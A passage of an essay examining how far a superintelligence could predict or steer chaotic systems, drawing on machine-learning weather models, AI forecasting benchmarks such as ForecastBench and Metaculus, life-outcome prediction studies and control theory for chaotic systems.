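Selz and Craig tested six such models by reducing the uncertainty in the starting data to a thousandth of its usual size. In a detailed physics-based model, the remaining errors grew very fast around storms and then spread outwards. None of the machine-learning models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth. Others showed fast growth only because of numerical noise, and for some models the result changed when the same program ran on a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues examined four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, but the models did not reproduce the rapid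 early growth at small scales well. Both teams started from the same date in June 2021, so testing a wider range of dates would make the result firmer.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is the training data, which record the weather on a coarse grid every few hours and so leave out fast, small-scale motion. The models learn the average effect of this missing motion on large weather patterns, but not how quickly errors in it grow.

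Pangu-Weather provided a convenient test because it comes in separate versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version but fast in the 1-hour version, much as they do in a physics-based model. However, the 1-hour version's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Leaving out the fast motion seems to improve the forecasts while making the physics less realistic.

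Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and it could reconstruct conditions up to 6.5 days in the past. This should be practically impossible with the full physics, because even the smallest errors grow extremely fast in reverse. The model must therefore have learned a smoother version of the atmosphere than the real one.

In their first paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested instead that small-scale errors may barely affect the large-scale weather, in which case the models lose little by leaving them out. They could point out that they compared their forecasts with real weather, not with another simulation, which would be a strong reply if overfitting weren't a real possibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn against assuming that a machine-learning model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a physics-based one, because what we know about error growth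 comes largely from physics-based simulations.

On current evidence, a perfect forecaster could probably predict large-scale weather in detail for two to three weeks, and possibly for a month, compared with nine or ten days now. That would be very valuable to farmers and power companies. But nothing suggests that any intelligence could predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year.

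### What stays predictable past the horizon

Averages and frequencies often remain predictable beyond the prediction horizon, as climate records show for the weather. In the turbulence model of Bandak and colleagues, for example, the flow became random, but the probabilities of different flows settled into the same pattern whatever kind of noise had set off the randomness.

Weather services already use this by running perhaps 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Palmer notes that aid agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending supplies. Now they choose a probability in advance and send supplies when the forecast probability passes it.

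Slow changes are also easier to predict than fast ones. The Madden–Julian oscillation is a large weather pattern that moves slowly across the tropics and affects hurricanes and heatwaves elsewhere. Forecasts of it remain good for about three to four weeks. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) describes a machine-learning tool that extended the range of three existing forecasting systems by two to eight days. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It did about as well overall as the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

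Better statistics can also improve forecasts. Detailed weather records cover only a few decades, so they contain few examples of slow patterns. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated weather, whose long-range forecasts improved as the simulated data grew. A superintelligence might generate and learn from far more simulated data.

Finally, physical constraints hold even when motion is chaotic. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but it can't rise higher than its energy allows. A carmaker planning ten years ahead can rely on similar constraints. It may not know who its competitors will be, but it knows none of them can sell more cars than people will buy.

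Even averages fail in some systems. Heninger and Johnson describe multistable chaos, in which a system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. Other systems follow one pattern for a long time and then switch abruptly to another. Lorenz called these "almost intransitive" in 1970 (quoted on an Iowa State University page). A forecaster who has seen only the first pattern will calculate a base rate that no longer holds after the switch. Unprecedented events cause a related problem. Machine-learning weather models, for example, have trouble with extremes more severe than any in their training data.

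### From weather to brains and societies

None of these numbers applies to human affairs. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory shows predictability must decay, but not how fast. Researchers have to measure how fast errors grow in each system, and this is hard to do for people.

Heninger looked for chaos at every level from molecules to societies for the research group AI Impacts. The group's *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that single neurons can be chaotic even under realistic conditions, and that the chaos in small networks can be very fast. In one network of guinea-pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Neurons can also behave quite regularly, and can switch between chaotic and regular behavior. The smell-processing part of a rabbit's brain is normally chaotic, but it falls into a regular rhythm when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned.

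The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is mixed. Electrical recordings during an epileptic seizure are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. By the formula above, measuring such a brain a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only three to five seconds. But a seizure is an unusual state, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or merely noise. It is also unclear whether random molecular events affect behaviour, because they might average out first. *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (RIKEN, 2024) reports a computational study by two of the institute's neuroscientists, who suggest that chaos helps brains estimate probabilities.

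AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict a human brain. This seems right, but it limits predictions of one person's exact behaviour much more than predictions of typical responses. An AI system that sells insurance can't work out the exact words a customer will use in an hour's time, but it only needs to know which offers people like her usually accept, and acceptance rates across many customers may be very stable.

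Heninger and Johnson argue that unpredictability might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, and especially to control someone precisely for a long time. One commenter on their essay replied that people are easy to manipulate, and that plenty of ordinary humans are good at it. They can both be right, because salesmen and confidence tricksters don't need to predict a brain second by second, but a plan that depends on a particular minister saying yes on a particular day is much more likely to fail.

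Societies contain both kinds of case. When millions of people make small independent choices, their differences largely cancel out, so an insurer can predict how many car accidents there will be next year without knowing who will crash. When people react to one another, small differences can grow. Traffic can flow chaotically, and AI Impacts found some evidence of chaos in financial markets, though it is hard to distinguish from noise. Unlike the weather, markets also change in response to predictions, because if someone finds a pattern in share prices, people will trade on it until it disappears.

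There is no agreed estimate of how fast errors grow in forecasts of a market or a government, so we can't use the formula to calculate how far ahead a superintelligence could predict either one. The best available evidence is forecasters' track record.

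## Are the best human forecasters already near the limit?

We can't tell from forecasters' track records how accurate anyone could have been. If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability f, the expected Brier score is the irreducible error, p(1 − p), plus the square of the forecaster's own mistake, (f − p)², and we observe only the total.

A small difference in score can also mean a useful advantage. In the earlier example, where the true chance was 70%, a forecast of 60% scored only 0.01 worse on average than a perfect one. Suppose the same event is listed on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the contract sells for 60 cents. Someone who knows the true chance can buy a contract worth 70 cents on average for 60 cents, a return of about 17% before fees. She will still lose her whole stake three times in ten, so she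 needs many such bets before she can count on a return close to that average.

A gap of 0.01 is also hard to detect. When the event happens, the perfect forecaster scores 0.07 better than her rival, and when it doesn't, she scores 0.13 worse. After 99 independent questions like this one, she would still be behind about one time in seven. Her expected lead would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 340 questions, which is more than many forecasting tournaments include.

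Comparing forecasters can show that some are below the limit. If one forecaster reliably beats another on the same questions, the loser was making avoidable mistakes, though the winner may have been making them too.

### The human record

In Tetlock's long study of expert predictions, published in 2005, the specialists were barely better than "dart-throwing chimps", as the economist Harford (2026) puts it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* A reader in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that world politics was close to unpredictable.

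Superforecasters made that conclusion look premature. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues compared how well superforecasters and regular forecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. According to the Hindustan Times, superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. So the regular forecasters were far below the limit. Nobody knew whether a better forecaster could outperform the superforecasters by a similar margin, and for several years there was no obvious candidate.

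### How AI caught up on ForecastBench

AI systems are now the obvious candidate to beat the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which tests them on 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of these, the "dataset questions", from sources such as economic statistics, conflict records and Wikipedia. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The answers can't be in any AI system's training data, because the events haven't happened when the questions are set.

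The human benchmark comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different sets, so the institute adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) put the superforecasters' Brier score at 0.081 and the best AI model's at 0.101. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that and the model's was 60% lower. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued in a straight line, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

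Most people expected it to take longer. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many who expected AI to win early also thought the win wouldn't mean much, because so many questions were about data-rich subjects like weather, sport and finance.

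The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The institute said the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results fitted a tie better than an AI lead.

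By October the superforecasters had 68.9 points and the best AI systems 68.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. Harford observes that even the superforecasters are much closer to guesswork than to perfection. That is true, but even a perfect forecaster couldn't score 100 unless every outcome were already certain. The highest achievable score might be 70, which would put the superforecasters near the limit, or 90, which would leave them well short of it.

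### Is a two-year-old human score a fair standard?

The strongest objections to the parity claim come from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score has not been updated since 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although trials have found that teams outperform individuals. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that they had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. About eight people answered each question, whereas even the company's basic commissions use at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives.

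These are good reasons to doubt that AI would match a well-run human team today, but they matter less for measuring how much forecasting can still improve. Skilled human forecasters now use AI in their research, so both sides could improve greatly without either pulling ahead. The improvement would be visible against a fixed standard. If future systems beat the 2024 superforecasters by a wide margin on comparable questions, then those superforecasters weren't near the limit, regardless of who would win a contest today.

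The difficulty is making the questions comparable. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It was still gathering human forecasts in mid-October.

### Did the AI systems just copy the market?

ForecastBench shows entrants in its main competition a recent market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, the best model in their sample, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a sensible way to win a competition, but the resulting scores measure the skill of the people whose trades and forecasts set the prices.

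In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) examined how much the entrants added beyond the market price. On market questions, the benchmark's own basic AI models scored 51.5 points without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have earned by submitting it unchanged.

Of the 527 entrants that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though two came close. Cassi's system had a Brier score about 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' median forecast was about 0.017 better. Other people had already singled out these two, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and each then passes the usual threshold for significance. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 57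 questions, and they had seen the market prices.

If the superforecasters' lead over the market wasn't luck, then market prices, which pool the judgement of many people, were well short of the limit. By the formula above, a gap of 0.017 means that the market's squared errors averaged at least 0.017, which corresponds to an error of about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.017 is 0.13).

The *Financial Times* ran a narrower test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system did no better and no worse than the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight a year, so a few good calls could account for the difference.

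Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score on the leaderboard's market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The scale depends on the whole pool of questions, which had become harder. A falling human score on this leaderboard is therefore no evidence that AI has improved.

### Professionals and AI on the same questions

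The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI and human forecasters on the same questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions about events up to May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered a third of these questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so that the bots couldn't copy them.

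Metaculus then combined the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the ten best bots' forecasts into another, and compared the two on 99 questions. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score that the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, they had scored −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

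The professionals still looked stronger as individuals, and nine of the ten finished above every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four of them did so in the summer tournament. The bot team scored −0.26, a gap small enough that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935).

The bots nearly closed a gap of 20 points within a year and then gained only one more point. We would expect this pattern if forecasters have a ceiling at about the level of human professionals. But the last two results are too close together, and too uncertain, to establish a trend. The professionals may also be improving as they use AI more.

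In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. On 5 September, bots finished first, second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 developing the winning bot. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

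A Cup has hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions, so winning one takes luck as well as skill. Three bots finishing in the top five is harder to attribute to luck than a single bot winning. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, so the professional tournaments are better evidence about the limit of human forecasting. The autumn Metaculus Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

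### The questions that planners need to answer

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few months away at most. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment points out that most of the questions with known answers are short-range. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

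Astral Codex Ten described other gaps in AI forecasting after conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, including conditional forecasting, which means estimating how likely one event is if another happens. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at this than at ordinary forecasts. The institute's experts were working on a new test and expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

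Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a firm's sales usually fall in the months after it cuts its prices, because it cuts them when demand is weak. A forecaster could correctly predict that sales will be low if the firm cuts its prices next month. But the chief executive needs to know whether the cut itself would reduce sales, and it probably wouldn't.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. The institute's researchers are trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how that decision affects the range of outcomes. The results may not fully apply to real politics or business, but they could show how much worse forecasters are at causal questions than at ordinary ones.

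Causal questions over several years matter most to the two rival firms from the beginning, and we know least about how close humans are to the limit on them. Superforecasters became good at ordinary questions partly by finding out when they were wrong. They rarely find this out on causal questions, so it would be surprising if they had reached the limit there.

### Why forecasters underestimate AI

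Forecasters have a poor record on AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, that year, and AI then solved one.

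Good forecasters will sometimes be surprised, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Questions about AI are also closely related, so a single mistake may explain a series of misses. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts accept this explanation and expect accuracy to return to normal. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting them slightly works badly for a technology that improves this fast.

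Some AI specialists, including people who worry about AI safety, have also predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, so at least some of the superforecasters' error there was probably avoidable.

Across all subjects, though, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The subjects included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

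### Why life outcomes resist prediction

The Fragile Families Challenge gives better evidence for a low ceiling, because every forecaster had the same information. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

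Even the best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables that an expert had chosen. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method, and almost every team predicted the same families badly.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to investigate the sources of prediction error in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). Some of the error was irreducible with the available data, because important events happened after the last survey or because the survey left out something that mattered. The rest was learning error, which arises because a few thousand families are too few to learn every pattern from, even when the data include the right variables.

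A superintelligence that had studied millions of other families could reduce the learning error, but it couldn't deduce from a survey taken when a child was nine that a parent would fall ill four years later. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that simple methods can sometimes extract most of the useful information from a dataset. The limit applies only to that dataset, though, and would be different for a forecaster who could phone the families every month.

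### Has the forecasting prediction held up?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting has held up so far. AI has caught up with strong human forecasters on mixed sets of short-range questions, but parity is consistent with the prediction. To refute it, AI would have to clearly outperform a practised team on political questions, with the team free to confer, update its forecasts and use ordinary software. The summer tournament came closest to such a test, and the professionals finished very slightly ahead.

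The prediction is more likely to be proved wrong than it was in 2025, when the bots were 20 points behind. Astral Codex Ten expected in July 2026 that it would be fairly clear within a year whether AI forecasters would level off near the best humans, and that the question would be settled within two.

Further gains by AI would be easier to interpret than a plateau. If AI kept beating strong human teams on hundreds of shared questions, the teams must have been making avoidable mistakes. A plateau could mean that both had reached the limit, but it could also mean that the AI systems shared a weakness, since they are trained on much the same human writing and use the same news and market prices. When Astral Codex Ten asked about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, one AI system estimated 7%, another 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. Such agreement could reflect accurate forecasts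 or a shared mistake.

One way to tell the difference is to fix known faults and see whether scores improve. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, reports that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability and are sometimes overconfident. Its author takes the easily fixed ones as a sign that the systems aren't close to their ceiling. If developers fixed them and accuracy hardly changed, the case for a ceiling at about the human level would be much stronger.

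It would also help to measure any AI lead in days as well as in Brier points. If an AI could forecast 600 days ahead as reliably as superforecasters can at 300, the difference in Brier scores might look small, but a firm deciding whether to build a factory would have 300 more days of warning.

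## Can an agent steer events that it cannot predict?

A superintelligence might be far better than humans at getting what it wants, even if nobody can forecast a rival or a government ten years ahead much better than the best humans do now. The limit on forecasting caps its power only if plans can't be better than the predictions behind them, which is step 3 of the argument. In a careful version of this claim, AI Impacts says that for many tasks, high skill requires predicting what will happen under each possible choice.

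Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so nobody could predict its path for more than 12 bounces, even after placing it with atomic precision. He argues that players who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A commenter on the forum version, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objected that this undermines his argument. The 12-bounce limit is real, but we can infer very little from it about how many points a good player can score.

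### Correcting instead of forecasting

Imagine balancing a broom upright on your palm. The further it leans, the faster it falls. Suppose its tilt doubles at every step and also receives an unpredictable push of up to 0.1 in either direction. If *x* is the tilt now, *w* the push and *u* the correction you make, the next tilt is

2x + w − u

Suppose you know the starting tilt exactly but have to choose all your corrections in advance. Your forecast can be wrong by 0.1 after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After twenty steps the error can reach

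0.1 × (2^20 − 1) ≈ 104,858

Now suppose you can measure the tilt at every step to within 0.05, and you make a correction of twice the measured value. The doubling turns the measurement error into at most 0.1, and the next push adds at most another 0.1:

2 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2

The tilt therefore always stays within 0.2 of upright. You still can't predict any of the pushes, but you can now confidently predict that the broom will be upright in a thousand steps, because you will be holding it there.

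To do as well over twenty steps without feedback, you would have to know every push in advance and the starting tilt to within about 0.0000002. With feedback, you need to sense and act quickly instead. The pinball commenter made a similar point about fusion reactors. The hot gas inside them is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems can hold it because they react quickly.

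### How much does an agent have to observe?

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of observation that this kind of control needs. If a quantity grows by a factor *a* at each step, so does the range of values it might have. A measurement of *R* bits can divide that range into 2^R parts and show which part contains the quantity. The range shrinks overall only if 2^R is greater than |a|, so the controller needs

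R > log₂|a|

bits per step. For the broom, *a* is 2, so it needs more than one bit. A sensor with only two possible readings supplies exactly one bit, and the possible tilt then grows by 0.1 at every step. Three readings can keep the tilt within 0.3, and four can keep it within 0.2.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest whole number of readings above *a* is always enough, even if the pushes are occasionally enormous. For any quantity that less than doubles at each step, one yes-or-no answer per step is enough. Most of the time, the sensor reports which side of the target the quantity is on. Every so often, it reports whether the quantity has left its expected range. If it has, the controller stops making corrections and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the quantity again. This lets the controller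 detect and recover from large pushes without predicting them.

These amounts of information are small, but a complicated system can be unstable in many ways at once, and the controller needs enough bits for each instability. Controlling every eddy in the atmosphere would take an impractical number of sensors.

### Steering chaos with small nudges

Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. In lectures in 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, because a small push would only move a chaotic system from one chaotic path to another. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes Dyson's opinion as the conventional one until 1990.

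That changed when Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, found a way to do roughly what von Neumann had wanted. A chaotic system doesn't settle into a repeating pattern, but it typically passes close to infinitely many paths that would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed them. These paths are unstable, so the system follows each one only briefly. The controller uses past measurements to locate the paths, selects one with the desired behaviour, and waits for the system to come near it. From then on, it slightly adjusts one setting at each pass to bring the system back to the path. The method doesn't require knowing the equations that govern the system.

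A simple model of a fish population shows how small the adjustments can be. Let *x* be this year's population as a fraction of the most that a lake could hold, and let next year's be

r × x × (1 − x)

where *r* is the breeding rate. At r = 3.8 the population is chaotic. It would stay at 0.737 if it were exactly there, but small deviations grow by a factor of 1.8 each year. Suppose it reaches 0.747. If the lake's manager does nothing, it will be 0.718 next year, almost twice as far from the target. By Dubé and Després's formula, the manager should raise *r* by about 9.3 times the deviation, to 3.893, for one year. That change of 2.4% brings the population to 0.736.

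The method has drawbacks. The smaller the adjustments the controller can make, the longer it has to wait for the system to come close enough, and a large random shock can knock the system off the path and force it to wait again. But Ott and colleagues pointed out that chaos can be an advantage, because small adjustments let the controller choose between many kinds of behaviour in a chaotic system but hardly change a system that already repeats itself. Laboratory experiments soon confirmed that the method works, and Auerbach, Grebogi and colleagues (1992) extended it to systems with any number of variables, using a model of only one or a few of them.

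*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) tested how far ahead a controller needs to forecast. In Lorenz's three-equation model, the state loops around one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times. The controller had to keep the state on one wing using only noisy measurements. It repeatedly ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state, and nudged the system whenever one of them showed a switch. Nudges about 3% as large as the typical measurement error could be enough, but random nudges didn't work. Control rarely succeeded when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half loops. With forecasts of four loops, the controller could keep the system on one wing for more than 100 loops.

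In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small nudges to avoid extreme events in another chaotic model, which the controller could only partly observe. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) used a much more realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller made an imperfect forecast one hour ahead and removed water vapour from the air near the sea surface where this would weaken the storm most, about 250 kilometres from its centre. The treated area could be less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with around 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But the version that intervened least failed, and the others would have to cut evaporation in the treated area by a quarter to a half. Nobody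 knows how to do that on the open ocean, or how to move the equipment every hour. The controller also had the advantage of forecasting with the same weather model that had generated the storm.

A controller that plans with a faulty model can choose actions that work only in the model. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used a machine-learning weather model to look for changes in wind and temperature that would reduce extreme rainfall. Their method reduced rain in the target area but moved some of it to neighbouring areas. A method from earlier research on attacking forecasting models made almost all the rain vanish, in some cases with no effect on the surroundings. That is physically unrealistic, so the method had probably exploited a flaw in the model. A superintelligence that searched hard for a good plan in an imperfect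 model of an economy might make the same mistake.

### Can control outrun prediction?

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that chaotic systems are also steerable, because anyone who can measure and model them well enough can direct them with very weak influences. The objection was that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it.

The objection is right that control requires information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit a controller observes lets it reduce the uncertainty about a system by at most one bit more than it could by acting blindly. Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and you have a button that reverses its state. Pressing the button blindly leaves the odds unchanged. If someone tells you whether the lamp is on, that one bit lets you make sure it is off.

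An agent also has to predict what its own actions will do in the time before it can next correct them. You couldn't balance the broom if you didn't know which way it would move when you moved your hand. Miyoshi and Sun's controller needed forecasts long enough to show a switch coming.

But an agent can keep a system on course for longer than it can forecast, so the objection is wrong if it denies this. The person with the broom looks one step ahead and can keep it upright indefinitely. The agent must stay involved, though. As another commenter put it, a chaotic system stops doing what you want when you lose your connection to it. Changing an election ten years from now with one clever remark today would take ten years of foresight, but a party that campaigns every week until then and drops whatever isn't working needs much less.

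The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of a decision-maker who adapts to a changing environment. If the decision-maker can adjust along the way, short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones, and can be more valuable even when adjusting is costly. A summary from the American Economic Association contrasts this with a farmer who needs a good forecast for the whole season because she can't change her crop if the weather turns out badly two months after she chooses it.

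### Acting well without knowing what will happen

Even when an agent gets only one chance, it can choose a plan that doesn't depend much on the forecast. Suppose a carmaker thinks electric and petrol cars are equally likely to dominate its market. A specialised factory earns $100 million if the firm guesses right and loses $60 million if it guesses wrong, so it earns $20 million on average. A flexible factory that can make either kind earns $50 million whichever dominates.

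The firm might do better still by delaying its decision. Suppose it can reserve a site for $10 million and build two years later, when it knows which cars people want, but the late start reduces its earnings to $80 million. It then makes $70 million whichever cars people want. Perfect foresight would have made $100 million, which is $80 million more than guessing, and waiting gains $50 million of that difference. Waiting would be worth much less if a rival took the market in the meantime.

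Reserves work in a similar way. A firm with a year's costs in the bank can survive a recession it didn't see coming. It needs to know roughly how often recessions happen and how bad they get, but not when the next one will start.

An agent can also make its surroundings easier to predict. A carmaker worried about the price of steel can sign a ten-year contract with a supplier. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a chaotic double pendulum, which rapid vibration can hold upright without any measurements because the vibration itself removes the instability. The pinball commenter suggested changing tax and insurance policy decades in advance so that fewer people build holiday homes on exposed coasts, which would reduce hurricane damage without anyone having to predict a hurricane.

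You can often predict a result without predicting how it will come about. If you play chess against someone much better than you, you can't predict her moves, but you can predict that she will win. She doesn't foresee the whole game either. She keeps choosing positions from which she can do well against most of your replies. The pinball commenter pointed out that a program can be far better than any human at the board game Go and still be unable to tell who will win a game between two human professionals. Another commenter replied that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. That is true, and similarly, excellent management may not save a firm that starts with a hundredth of its rival's capital.

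### When feedback isn't enough

Feedback turns some long-range goals into a series of short-range tasks. This blurs Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term work, where they expect AI to excel, and long-term strategy. If an AI-run firm can grow for ten years mostly by setting prices well each day and fixing faults before they spread, its short-term skills will give it a long-term advantage too. But the human-run firm can also use feedback, and it has AI tools to help. The machine's advantage would depend on how much sooner it noticed problems and how much better it responded.

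Useful feedback on some goals comes too late. A firm sees its sales every day, but it may take ten years to find out whether a research programme was worth the money. If the firm steered only by sales, it might cancel the research it would later need most.

Delays make control much harder when errors grow quickly. If you could measure and correct the broom's tilt only once every ten steps, the tilt could drift by more than 150 between corrections instead of 0.2. Thinking faster wouldn't help if the delay came from a clinical trial or a planning inquiry.

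Opponents can also push back. The limit of 0.2 holds even if an opponent chooses every push, as long as no push is larger than 0.1, but an opponent whose pushes are as strong as your corrections can cancel them. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted that opponents with faster feedback could undo a more intelligent agent's influence, and that they could make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers. For example, if a tax office picks firms to audit at random, no firm can predict when it will be audited, however clever it is. A firm can't plan to cheat only in the years when nobody will check, but it can still protect itself by keeping honest accounts.

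Some mistakes can't be corrected. Suppose your largest correction to the broom is 1 per step, about twice what you normally need. If the tilt ever exceeds 1.1, it will keep growing whatever you do, because even the largest correction and a lucky push together can't offset the doubling. Missing three measurements in a row could let the tilt get that large. A firm can reach a similar point by borrowing too much or losing its customers' trust, so it has to look far enough ahead to recognise such dangers while it can still avoid them.

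## How far ahead does it pay to plan?

A firm that doesn't look far enough ahead can make a mistake it can't undo. But planning further ahead isn't always better, because a longer plan relies more on the planner's idea of how the world works, which may be wrong.

Suppose a firm can follow a simple plan worth $10 million or one of ten elaborate plans, each really worth $8 million. It values the simple plan correctly. Its estimate for each elaborate plan is equally likely to be $5 million too high or $5 million too low, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them looks as if it is worth $13 million is

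1 − (½)^10 ≈ 99.9%

so the firm will almost certainly choose a worse plan. If it considered only one elaborate plan, it would make this mistake half the time. With errors of $1 million instead of $5 million, it would never make the mistake, and it would also recognise an elaborate plan that was really worth $15 million.

### A longer horizon needs a better model

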